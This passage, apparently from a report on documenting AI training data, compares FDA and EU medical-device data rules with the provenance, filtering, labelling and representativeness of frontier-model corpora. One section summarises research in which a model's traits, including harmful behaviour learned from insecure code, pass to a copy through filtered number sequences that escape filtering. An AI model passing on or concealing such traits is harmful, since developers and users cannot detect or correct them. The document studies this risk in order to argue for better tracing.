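Licence information needs particular care. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used mostly for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the licence labels the team checked were wrong. A developer that copies the label from a hosting site may enter the wrong licence in its register. The developer should record the original licence and where it found it. If there is none, it should enter "not found", which doesn't mean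 anyone may use the data.

Permissions can also change. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by the same initiative, examined about 14,000 web domains that feed public training corpora. Within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had fully closed off more than 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and more than 28% of those from its most important, actively maintained sources. An entry stating that a site "allows crawling" therefore means little without a date. These studies covered public datasets, and outsiders cannot tell whether the private corpora of frontier developers are better or worse documented.

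Consent is harder to carry over from device practice, because developers crawl forum posts without asking the people who wrote them for signed consent, and no ethics committee reviews the crawl. Where the text contains personal data, developers in Europe generally rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis under the GDPR that requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, but not to obtain consent. The register can include the legal basis and a link to that assessment. It should not label the data "consented" just because the page was public.

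### Text that other models wrote

Frontier developers also train on text from other models, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or rewritten web pages. The FDA's two questions about synthetic data, how the maker generated them and why they are fit for purpose, apply here too. The FDA's definition of synthetic data fits less well, because the FDA expects such data to contain no real information about individuals. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, including names and addresses, so developers cannot assume that generated text is free of personal data.

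The register also has to identify the generating model, because a model can pass on traits that are invisible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

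The researchers then tested a more worrying trait. They trained a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and again had it generate numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, while the original gave none. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points. The researchers also proved mathematically, under simplified conditions, that if two models begin with the same internal numbers, a small training step on one model's outputs pulls the other towards it.

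These experiments were artificial, since developers rarely train a model on nothing but numbers from a model with a planted preference. But developers often use one model to generate data for another built on the same base, and the effect appeared under that condition. Filtering the text, which the next section covers, did not prevent it. A developer who later finds that a model behaves badly needs to be able to find every dataset the model produced and every newer model trained on those datasets.

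The entry should give the exact version of the generating model, the base model it came from, the prompts, the generation date and any source texts. A product name doesn't identify the version, because developers update products without renaming them. If the generating model belongs to another company, the developer may not be able to find out which base model it came from. The developer can then record who has that information, as the FDA suggests for inaccessible medical data.

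### An example: a register for ten trillion tokens

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens: 7 trillion from a web crawl, 1 trillion of licensed text, 1 trillion of code, 0.8 trillion of synthetic text and 0.2 trillion from users' conversations with its chatbot. The table shows how fully the developer could fill in fields like those used for medical devices for each part of the corpus.

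| Part and share | Named source | Dates | Basis for use | Often unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, 70% | Domain and page address | Time of crawl | Site terms and robots.txt on that date; legal basis for personal data | Author, date of writing, original publisher |
| Licensed text, 10% | Publisher and title, or broker | Publication and delivery | Contract | Whether the seller held all the rights |
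| Code, 10% | Repository and file version | Last change and download | Licence file | Origin of code copied from elsewhere |
| Synthetic text, 8% | Generating model, version and base model | Generation | Model's terms of use; rights in source texts | Data behind the generating model |
| User conversations, 2% | Product and coded account number | Conversation | Consent or account setting on that date | Rights in text that users pasted in |

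The developer can give the size, version and extraction date for all five parts. It can also state inclusion and exclusion criteria, though for the crawl these are rules about languages and sites, not about patients as in a clinical study. The original purpose is clearest for the conversations, because people were using the chatbot to get help. If a user later withdraws permission, the developer can use the coded account number and the version history to find which datasets contain that user's conversations and which models trained on them.

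The most specific source identified for the web crawl is the domain, so at least 70% of the corpus has only domain-level provenance. The page addresses can be used to find individual pages again, but they don't show who wrote them or what those people agreed to. If half of the synthetic text, or 0.4 trillion tokens, consists of rewritten pages from the crawl, the content of that half can also be traced only to domains, and the share rises to 74%. If a register listed the rewritten pages only as "synthetic", readers could not tell that their content came from the crawl.

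The entry for those pages might read: "SYN-02, version 3; 0.4 trillion tokens; rewritten from WEB-01, version 5; generated 4–19 March 2026 by model M2, version 2.1, from base model B2; prompt set 7; known limitation: may repeat errors and personal data from the source pages." A reader can use this entry to trace the text back to the crawl and to find what else it is related to through the base model.

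The shares also depend on whether the developer counts the tokens it stored or the tokens it used in training, because developers often repeat their best data. If the developer trains the model on the licensed text three times and everything else once, the training total is 12 trillion tokens, and the web crawl's share falls from 70% to 58%. Both figures are correct, so the register should give both and state how many times each part was used.

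Some fields will be impossible to fill in. For these, the developer should enter "unknown" with a reason, and name anyone who might have the answer, because a blank could mean that nobody looked. The reason also helps readers tell a limit of the source, such as "Author unknown; the site does not publish names," from a problem the developer can still fix, such as "Contract not located."

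## Documenting how data were cleaned, filtered and labelled

The last part of a provenance record covers what the developer did to the data between collection and training, including deleting entries, altering others and attaching labels. Any of these steps can change what a model learns or make it perform better in tests than in use.

### Cleaning

In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA accepts that manufacturers may need to remove incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records from development data to train a model well. It asks them to describe how they judged quality, which records they kept or excluded, and how they handled missing values. It also asks them to state whether each processing step is part of the device. For example, a program that turns sideways X-rays upright might run inside the device on every new image, or engineers might have used it only once, to prepare the training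 set. In the second case, hospitals may send the device sideways images unlike any it was trained on.

Missing values need the same care. If the X-ray company also uses patients' ages, and hospital B often leaves the age blank for emergency admissions, deleting the incomplete records would remove many of the most urgent cases. Filling the blanks with the average age would keep those cases but record an invented age for each. A reviewer can judge either choice only if the company reports it and the number of records affected.

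The FDA is stricter about test data. It says manufacturers should process them only in ways that reflect the data the device will receive in real use, and should show that each step matches one in the finished product. Suppose 200 of the company's 2,000 test images are blurred, and the software is right on 95% of the clear images but only 70% of the blurred ones. Its overall score is 92.5%. If the company deletes the blurred images first, it can report 95%. That figure is fair only if the product also rejects blurred images, and users then need to know that it rejects one image in ten.

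### Deciding the right answers

To score a model, someone has to decide the right answer for each case. The FDA calls this answer the reference standard, the best available statement of the patient's true condition. For a collapsed lung, it could be radiologists' reading of the X-ray given to the model, or a same-day CT scan, which can show small collapses that an X-ray misses.

The FDA asks how the manufacturer set the standard, how uncertain it is, and what the manufacturer did when the answer was unclear or missing. Leaving out unclear cases makes the test easier, because images that divide radiologists are probably hard for software too. If clinicians set the standard, the manufacturer should report their number and qualifications, their grading instructions, what information they saw and what was hidden from them. It should also report how much their answers varied and whether that much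 variation is normal for the task.

Annotation is the broader task of labelling data, for training as well as testing. The FDA asks about the annotators' expertise and instructions, how the manufacturer checked their work and settled disagreements, and how it will correct wrong labels. It recommends that annotators work without seeing each other's decisions. A junior radiologist who can see a senior colleague's label may agree with it only out of deference.

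Innolitics describes two common ways to settle disagreements between readers. In the first, two readers label each case and a third decides where they differ. In the second, three readers label every case and a program takes the majority, or the median for a measurement. Both methods should give the same yes-or-no label, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. The extra readings in the second method cost more, but they show how often a third expert disagrees with a label that the first two agreed on.

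### What public device files show

In May 2026 the FDA cleared Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which marks possible nodules on chest CT scans during lung cancer screening. According to Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*, which reproduces the public 510(k) summary, Fujifilm tested the software on 300 scans, 100 with nodules and 200 without. Fifteen US board-certified thoracic radiologists read the scans with and without the software's help. Innolitics' table lists three more radiologists with the same qualification but does not give their role. They may have set the reference standard, since panels that do this commonly have three members.

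The software found 78.3% of the nodules and made 0.76 false marks per scan. Both figures depend on the reference standard. If the false-mark rate covers all 300 scans, there were about 228 false marks, and some could be real nodules that the experts missed. In its device description, Fujifilm identifies the training data only as chest CT images.

Another file that Innolitics analysed describes the reference standard more clearly. Three board-certified radiologists, each with at least 10 years of experience, labelled every image by hand, but the manufacturer gave no rule for settling disagreements. Innolitics also found that the manufacturer of a chest X-ray device used three "ground truthers" without stating their qualifications. FDA reviewers may have seen more than these public summaries contain, but other readers cannot tell how far to trust the labels used to calculate the scores.

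### European law and data standards

Article 10(2) of the AI Act will require data governance to cover annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation, according to the European Commission's online text. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure. Datasets must be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Annex IV requires the technical file to include labelling and cleaning procedures, as the German technology association VDE notes. Article 10 does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of annotators, so manufacturers look to standards for more detail.

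The most specific document on this for devices is *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (PAS 63621), which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in March 2026. Under it, manufacturers set acceptance criteria for their data and check every dataset against them before use. If a dataset fails, they must document whether the data or the process was at fault. An annex gives examples of criteria for excluding data. However, the IEC defines data quality as meeting the manufacturer's own requirements, so a company can pass with weak criteria if it gives a rationale for them. The document is also provisional, since the IEC automatically withdraws specifications of this type after four years.

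According to BSI, the British standards body, the IEC refers manufacturers to other standards, including the ISO/IEC 5259 series, for detailed quality measures. That series is already published and applies to machine learning in general. Part 4 covers how to organise the labelling of training data, and CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) is a draft for adopting it in Europe. Manufacturers can also use IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Quality Management of Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an active standard that covers annotation records.

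None of these is a harmonised standard for Article 10. The European standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, could become one, but it was still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

### Filters for trillions of tokens

Frontier developers make similar choices about far more data. The Chinese company Moonshot pretrained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 90,000 years to read that much text.

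Programs therefore select which pages to keep. They may reject pages that are in the wrong language, have too little text, or are scored as harmful by another model. The record should list these rules as inclusion and exclusion criteria, with the version of any model that applies them, the cut-off scores and the amount of data each rule removed.

People should also check samples of what the filter removed and what it kept. Suppose 1% of 10 million pages are harmful, and a filter removes 90% of those but also 2% of the harmless pages. It discards 90,000 harmful pages and 198,000 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of what it discards is harmless. If many of those harmless pages give advice on sexual health, the model may learn less about that subject, and nobody could tell from the total number removed.

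Deduplication, which removes repeated text, needs its own entry. The developer should state how similar two documents must be to count as copies, and which copy the program keeps. If it keeps another site's copy of a newspaper article and deletes the original, the register will name the wrong source and perhaps the wrong licence.

The FDA's rule on processing test data also carries over to frontier AI. If a developer corrects the spelling in its test prompts but its product doesn't correct users' spelling, the score will probably be too high.

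### A filter with a measured effect

In October 2026 Moonshot published a rare measurement of a filter's effect. It was preparing to release the weights (the internal numbers that let anyone run or modify a model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained without the filter solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

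*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise as it scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the increase to security content in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both but kept general coding tasks. In the hacking test, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose.

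The filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot's Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so filtering the new data would not remove what K3 had already learned.

Even the 9.5-point difference may be less reliable than it seems. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19, 17, 7 and 18. A larger test could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the filtered model solved just two fewer, which could easily happen by chance.

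A device-style record of the decision would build on Moonshot's account as follows:

| Item | Moonshot's account | What the record should also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Limit misuse of an open model | Who approved the filter, and the highest hacking score they would accept |
| Material removed | Security-related data and reinforcement learning tasks | A written definition with borderline cases, the filter's version and cut-off, and the amount removed |
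| Material kept | General coding tasks | Results of checking samples for cyberattack material that the filter missed |
| Effect | 90.5% without the filter, 81% with it | The number of test tasks, the margin of error, and any loss of skill in ordinary coding or fixing security flaws |
| Versions | An unfiltered version and the released model | The exact dataset behind each |

The maximum acceptable score is the most useful addition. Under the IEC specification, manufacturers set such criteria during planning, before they check the data. Moonshot's stated principle was that it did not want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Under that principle, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

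### People and models as annotators

Developers can record nearly everything the FDA asks about annotators when they document the people who rate a model's answers in post-training. This includes the raters' expertise, their instructions and how they settled disagreements. Developers should also record whether the raters knew which model had written each answer.

A reference standard is harder to set for requests with no single right answer, such as writing a cover letter. A majority vote would hide differences in taste, so the developer should keep each rater's vote. It should also state what it assumes the votes measure, as Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A developer might treat the votes as evidence of accuracy when the raters were mostly rewarding confident writing.

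Where a question does have a right answer, the developer should measure how well the raters agree. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two raters check 1,000 chatbot answers for dangerous medical advice. Each flags 100 answers, or 10%, and they make the same decision on 920, or 92%:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Rater A passes** | 40 | 860 | 900 |
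| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The raters would often agree even if they flagged answers at random. Both would flag the same answer 1% of the time (10% × 10%), and both would pass it 81% of the time (90% × 90%), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

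A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 92% agreement rate overstates how consistently the raters flagged answers, because when one rater flagged an answer, the other flagged it only 60% of the time. If one rater flagged 10% of answers and the other flagged none, they would still agree on 90% of answers, but their kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. With the same 92% agreement, two raters who each flagged half the answers would have a kappa of 0.84. The developer should therefore report the counts as well. Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong, since both may be following the same bad instructions.

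Developers also use models as graders, because people cannot review millions of answers. The record should state the grader's version, instructions and scoring criteria, and how closely it agreed with qualified people on a sample. Running one grader three times and taking the majority is closer to asking one radiologist the same question three times than to consulting a panel of three experts. It tests consistency but may repeat the same mistake.

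The IEC specification is a weaker guide to reinforcement learning. It calls for the rules by which reinforcement learning generates data, where applicable. But it also lets manufacturers skip data planning, with a documented reason, when a method does not take data as input, and it gives reinforcement learning as an example. Frontier developers still choose the tasks and graders, and Moonshot traced part of its model's hacking ability to such tasks. Developers should document reinforcement learning tasks as carefully as the text they collect.

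## Showing that the data represent the people and settings served

A dataset can have a complete provenance record and careful labels and still not represent the patients a device will be used on. If all the X-ray company's images come from adults at large city hospitals, nobody knows how well its software works on children or in a rural clinic. Regulators therefore ask device makers which patients, equipment and places their data cover, and how well the product performs for each group.

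### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

A model can learn any pattern that helps it predict the labels, even one that has nothing to do with disease. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a model that was more likely to call a skin lesion cancerous if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancers. Another model detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner and from "urgent" flags. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut raises a model's scores on data from the same source, but the model can fail on data from elsewhere.

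*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how a model can use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting disease. The researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on new images from both and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

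The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The likely reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's, so the model could use the hospital to predict pneumonia. A second model identified the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model on each hospital separately, so that differences between the hospitals could not help it, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

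Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, scores rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the researchers could have missed a modest drop there when the rates were equal. Their explanation is still convincing because they changed one factor at a time.

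Performance often falls at new sites, but the size of the drop varies widely. *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC. In a smaller review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a commercial prostate cancer tool fell only from 0.95 to 0.91.

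Shortcuts can also be hard to find. *Mask of Truth* tested whether models could still make a diagnosis with parts of the medical images hidden. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in glaucoma detection, where other methods suggested they might exist. A record of which scanner and hospital produced each image at least lets a reviewer see whether most of the diseased patients came from one place.

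### What the FDA asks manufacturers to show

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their data represent the intended patients. The X-ray company's answers might cover the following:

| FDA item | What the X-ray company could report |
|---|---|
| Disease | Numbers of large, small and absent lung collapses, and other lung conditions |
| Patients | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, height and weight |
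| Equipment and conditions | Scanner models, portable or fixed machines, patients standing or lying down |
| Sites | Location and type of each hospital |
| Foreign test data | How the patients, the disease and medical practice compare with those in the United States |
| Unknown characteristics | Why the information is missing and why the data are still usable |

The company should also show how these characteristics are distributed and report results for the relevant subgroups. If its training and test data differ, it should point out the differences and justify them.

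The range of disease can matter as much as the range of patients. Hahlbohm and colleagues used scans from 1,038 patients at a German hospital to test a model that finds blood clots in the lungs. The model missed none of the 136 clots in the central arteries, 55 of the 303 in the next branches, and 45 of the 72 that were only in the smallest branches. Overall, it found 80% of the clots. Without the patients who had clots only in the smallest branches, the figure would have been 87%. Doctors disagree about how much these smallest clots matter, which is a good reason to report the results for them separately.

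The FDA generally considers a single site inadequate to show that data are representative. It suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, and that a mix of large academic and community hospitals may help. The X-ray company has three hospitals, but all its test images come from one, so it would probably need more test sites. Three sites are a starting point, because three big-city teaching hospitals could share the same scanners and kinds of patients. The FDA also warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US test data than other devices, because models can be sensitive to local patterns.

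Software that rejects poor images can undo this work. The rejected images may come mostly from patients too ill to hold still, and these may be the hardest cases. The FDA suggests checking how many cases the software rejects and recalculating the results as if it had failed on all of them. In the previous section's example, the software was right on 95% of 1,800 clear images and could have rejected 200 blurred ones. If those 200 counted as failures, it would be right on 1,710 of 2,000 images, or 85.5%.

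### How many cases a subgroup needs

Suppose 100 of the X-ray company's 2,000 test images show a collapsed lung, and 20 of those come from patients over 80. The software detects 16 of the 20. The estimated detection rate is 80%, but another 20 patients could easily have given a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of positive cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are:

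[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 of 20, this gives (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or about 58% to 92%. The software might miss one collapsed lung in 12 among patients over 80, or more than two in five. More cases narrow the interval:

| Detected | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 64 of 80 | 80% | 70% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

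Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Only patients with the disease count towards a detection rate, so at the same rates the company would need 40,000 test images to get 400 positive ones from patients over 80. It would do better to seek out such cases and report them as a separate group. If some patients contribute several images, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because those images are not independent.

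The FDA generally expects manufacturers to compare the lower end of the interval, not just the estimate, with a goal set in advance. If the goal were 75%, 320 of 400 would pass and 64 of 80 would not. This expectation applies to a device's main results and to any specific claim about a subgroup. If the manufacturer makes no such claim, the draft calls only for a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup. The company could therefore report 16 of 20 with its interval, but it could not claim that the software works as well for people over 80 as for everyone else.

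Large datasets can reveal differences in a model's performance between groups of patients that small ones cannot. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a chest X-ray model on five datasets from three countries. In the largest, with 357,167 images, the model was more likely to classify ill patients as healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rate of this error was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. Younger patients may have milder disease that is harder to see, but on a separate set of 666 images, the model's gaps between groups were larger than those of three radiologists, even though its overall accuracy was about the same.

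The results for rarer conditions are weaker. The largest gap between the sexes in the Spanish dataset was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a reported interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images had that finding. If half came from women, an ordinary calculation would put the uncertainty at roughly 15 points either way.

When developers test many subgroups, some gaps will appear by chance. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published cases and changed only the patient's stated race and sex. They made 216 comparisons between racial groups and found 10 statistically significant differences, which they took as evidence of bias. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 11. Developers should choose their main subgroups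 before they see results, as the FDA recommends, and state how many comparisons they made.

### European law and the STANDING Together recommendations

Article 10(3) of the AI Act will require training, validation and test data to have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups a high-risk system is meant for. Under Article 10(4), the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. The European Commission's text doesn't set a minimum number of sites or list patient characteristics.

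Providers may combine datasets to meet the requirements. The X-ray company could, for example, get its older patients from one hospital and its younger ones from another. But if one hospital also supplied most of the collapsed lungs, the model could learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease, which is the problem Zech and colleagues found. The company should therefore report how the disease is distributed within each source, as well as the totals.

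To compare results by ethnicity, a provider has to know patients' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act had an exception in Article 10(5), which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses. The 2026 omnibus moved the exception to a new article (*Article 4a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The provider must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, control access to them, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them.

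Age and sex are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive categories, so the exception matters mainly for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and health. Nobody can repeat the analysis once the data have been deleted as required, so the provider should keep anonymous counts and results for each group, along with the method it used.

Article 4a also lets providers of other AI systems and models use sensitive data on the same conditions. Frontier developers now have a legal route to some of the subgroup testing that device makers must do, but the article does not require them to look for bias. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep this extension narrow and strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

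Health researchers have written more detailed advice. STANDING Together, a project with more than 350 contributors from 58 countries, published 29 recommendations in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), 18 of them are about documenting health datasets, starting with a plain-language summary, and the rest are about using the datasets. The University of Birmingham's *New standards released to ensure medical AI is safe and effective* adds that the recommendations cover reporting of age, sex, gender, race and ethnicity, along with each dataset's limitations.

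The project's contributors assume that every dataset has limitations, and they count failing to report them as another limitation. Frontier developers could adopt that rule unchanged. The university overstates what the recommendations do when it says they ensure that datasets represent the full diversity of people. A curator can follow all the documentation advice and still publish a dataset with almost no Black patients, though readers would know about the gap.

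### What a frontier model could be representative of

The X-ray company can compare the people in its data with the people who might have a collapsed lung. A frontier developer first has to choose a population, such as everyone alive, everyone online or its current users, and each choice gives a different result. Current users are the easiest to count but a poor target on their own, since people whose language the model handles badly have less reason to use it.

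Web data are far from matching any of these populations in language. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) estimate in *M-GATE* that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, while Fijian makes up 0.0001%. Polish has about 40 million speakers and a 2.04% share, while Arabic has about 370 million speakers and a 0.65% share, so Polish has about 29 times as much text per speaker.

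Most of the FDA's items have a rough equivalent in a general-purpose model's data:

| Device item | Equivalent for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Range of disease | Subject areas, and easy to difficult tasks within each |
| Patient groups | Languages, dialects and, where known, age and other characteristics of users |
| Equipment and conditions | Typed text, speech, photographs and scanned documents |
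| Sites | Web domains, publishers and the companies that supply raters |
| Foreign data | Translated text, or advice written for another country's laws and services |
| Unknown characteristics | Authors' age, sex and location, which most web pages do not give |

A language label can hide important gaps. Text labeled "Arabic" may be mostly in the formal written standard, with little of what people speak in Morocco or Iraq. A corpus may contain plenty of Spanish but very little about Bolivian employment law. The developer can report the subject areas within each major language and the main countries its sources come from. It can estimate these with a classifier, provided it also reports how often the classifier is wrong for each language.

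Frontier models can learn shortcuts too. If one company supplied most of the highly rated answers, and its writers liked long answers with many headings, the model could learn to produce that format rather than accurate answers. The developer can check for this by comparing ratings among answers from the same supplier, much as Zech and colleagues tested within each hospital.

### Uneven performance between languages

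Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then used three other models to judge how much of the meaning was preserved. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The gap for languages with little data has been narrowing as companies release new models. The amount of text may not be the only cause, because companies also put more effort into training and testing for major languages.

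Tests published in March and April 2026 still found large gaps between languages for some models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of languages with plenty of data and 79.4 on sequences of languages with little. The next-best model on the low-data sequences scored 64.4. *Left Behind* (2026) reports that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh or Mongolian than in English. The only model designed for many languages did worst, and answered in a related but wrong language. A list of supported languages is therefore poor evidence that a model works in them.

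The amount of data does not explain every result. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, scored consistently high in Swahili, which had the most web text of the 14 African languages compared. But in *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test, GPT-5.2 scored lower in Swahili than in the nine other African languages when given the relevant evidence. Its Swahili score was 71.2, compared with an average of 81.9 across all ten languages and 97.5 in English. Without the evidence, its Swahili score was still third from last among the ten. The test questions could be part of the reason. Either way, a developer cannot rely on the amount of text instead of testing each language on the task.

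Some developers publish results by language. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in early 2026, was its first to include the gap between English and several low-resource languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives the scores of its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, as percentages of their English scores on a general knowledge test that covers 42 languages. These relative scores are easy to compare but can make gaps look small. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 81% in another language, its relative score is 90%, but its error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

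Knowledge tests also do not show how well a model commands a language. When Burkert and colleagues had models look for grammatical errors, the best scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though linguists had chosen sentences that current models found hard. The test left out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish, and most spoken dialects.

### Why training data need not match a population

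The best mix of data for training a model can differ from the mix in the world, so a fair pretraining corpus need not give each language the same share as its speakers have of the world's population. In the experiments by Zech and colleagues, the natural pneumonia rates at the two hospitals encouraged a shortcut, and artificially balancing the rates removed it. Device makers may also include extra cases of a rare disease so that the model has enough to learn from.

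Small languages may not have enough text to reach the share a developer chooses. If Fijian made up 0.0001% of a web crawl of 7 trillion tokens, the crawl would contain about 7 million tokens of Fijian. To raise that share to 0.1%, the developer would have to repeat every page about 1,000 times, and the model would probably memorise the pages more than it improved its Fijian. Commissioning new text or recording speech would help more. A model can also apply much of what it learns in one language to another, so cutting the English text in proportion to the number of English speakers could make the model worse for everyone.

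Training data that match what people write or believe could be harmful in some subjects. If a quarter of web pages about a vaccine repeat a false rumour, the developer has no reason to keep that proportion. The record should therefore give the shares of languages, regions and subjects before and after the developer adjusted them, explain why it did so, and not call the mixture representative.

Developers use test data for a different purpose, to estimate how the model will perform for some group of people, so the data have to reflect that group and what its members do with the model. The developer can still include extra examples from small groups if it weights them correctly when calculating the overall score.

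Suppose 80% of requests are in English, 15% in Spanish and 5% in Yoruba, and the model answers 95%, 92% and 70% of them correctly. The weighted average of 93.3% is accurate for the service as a whole but doesn't show that the model gets 30% of the Yoruba requests wrong. The developer should report all three results, each with its interval and number of test cases, and explain how it chose the requests.

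## Keeping test data separate from training data

A test set that represents a product's users well can still give a misleading score if some of its cases were also in the training data. Engineers call this leakage, or usually contamination when the test is a published set of questions for language models.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to record

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they divided their development data, what they used each part for, and what controls kept the test data out of development. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The X-ray company's record could be as short as three lines, one each for its training, tuning and test images, naming the hospitals that supplied them.

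A manufacturer that starts from a pretrained model should also name the pretraining dataset. The X-ray company can't name it if it builds on another firm's general-purpose model, which may have been trained on hospital C's images. It could instead test on images that hospital C took after the model's developer stopped collecting data.

The FDA also asks for a version history. The manufacturer should explain any differences between the version it tested and the one it releases, and assess whether they affect safety or effectiveness. One purpose is to show that nobody adjusted the model in response to the test data without the FDA's agreement. Suppose the software misses 12 of the 100 collapsed lungs in the test, and engineers study those 12 images and change the software until it catches 8 of them. The detection rate rises from 88% to 96%, but the engineers have now used the test images for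 development, so the company needs new images to find out whether the software really improved.

### Controls on reusing test data

Good test images are expensive, so manufacturers may want to reuse them across versions of a product. The FDA discourages this in its final guidance on radiology detection software, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022). It warns that software can become tuned to a test set that is used repeatedly, even if nobody intends it.

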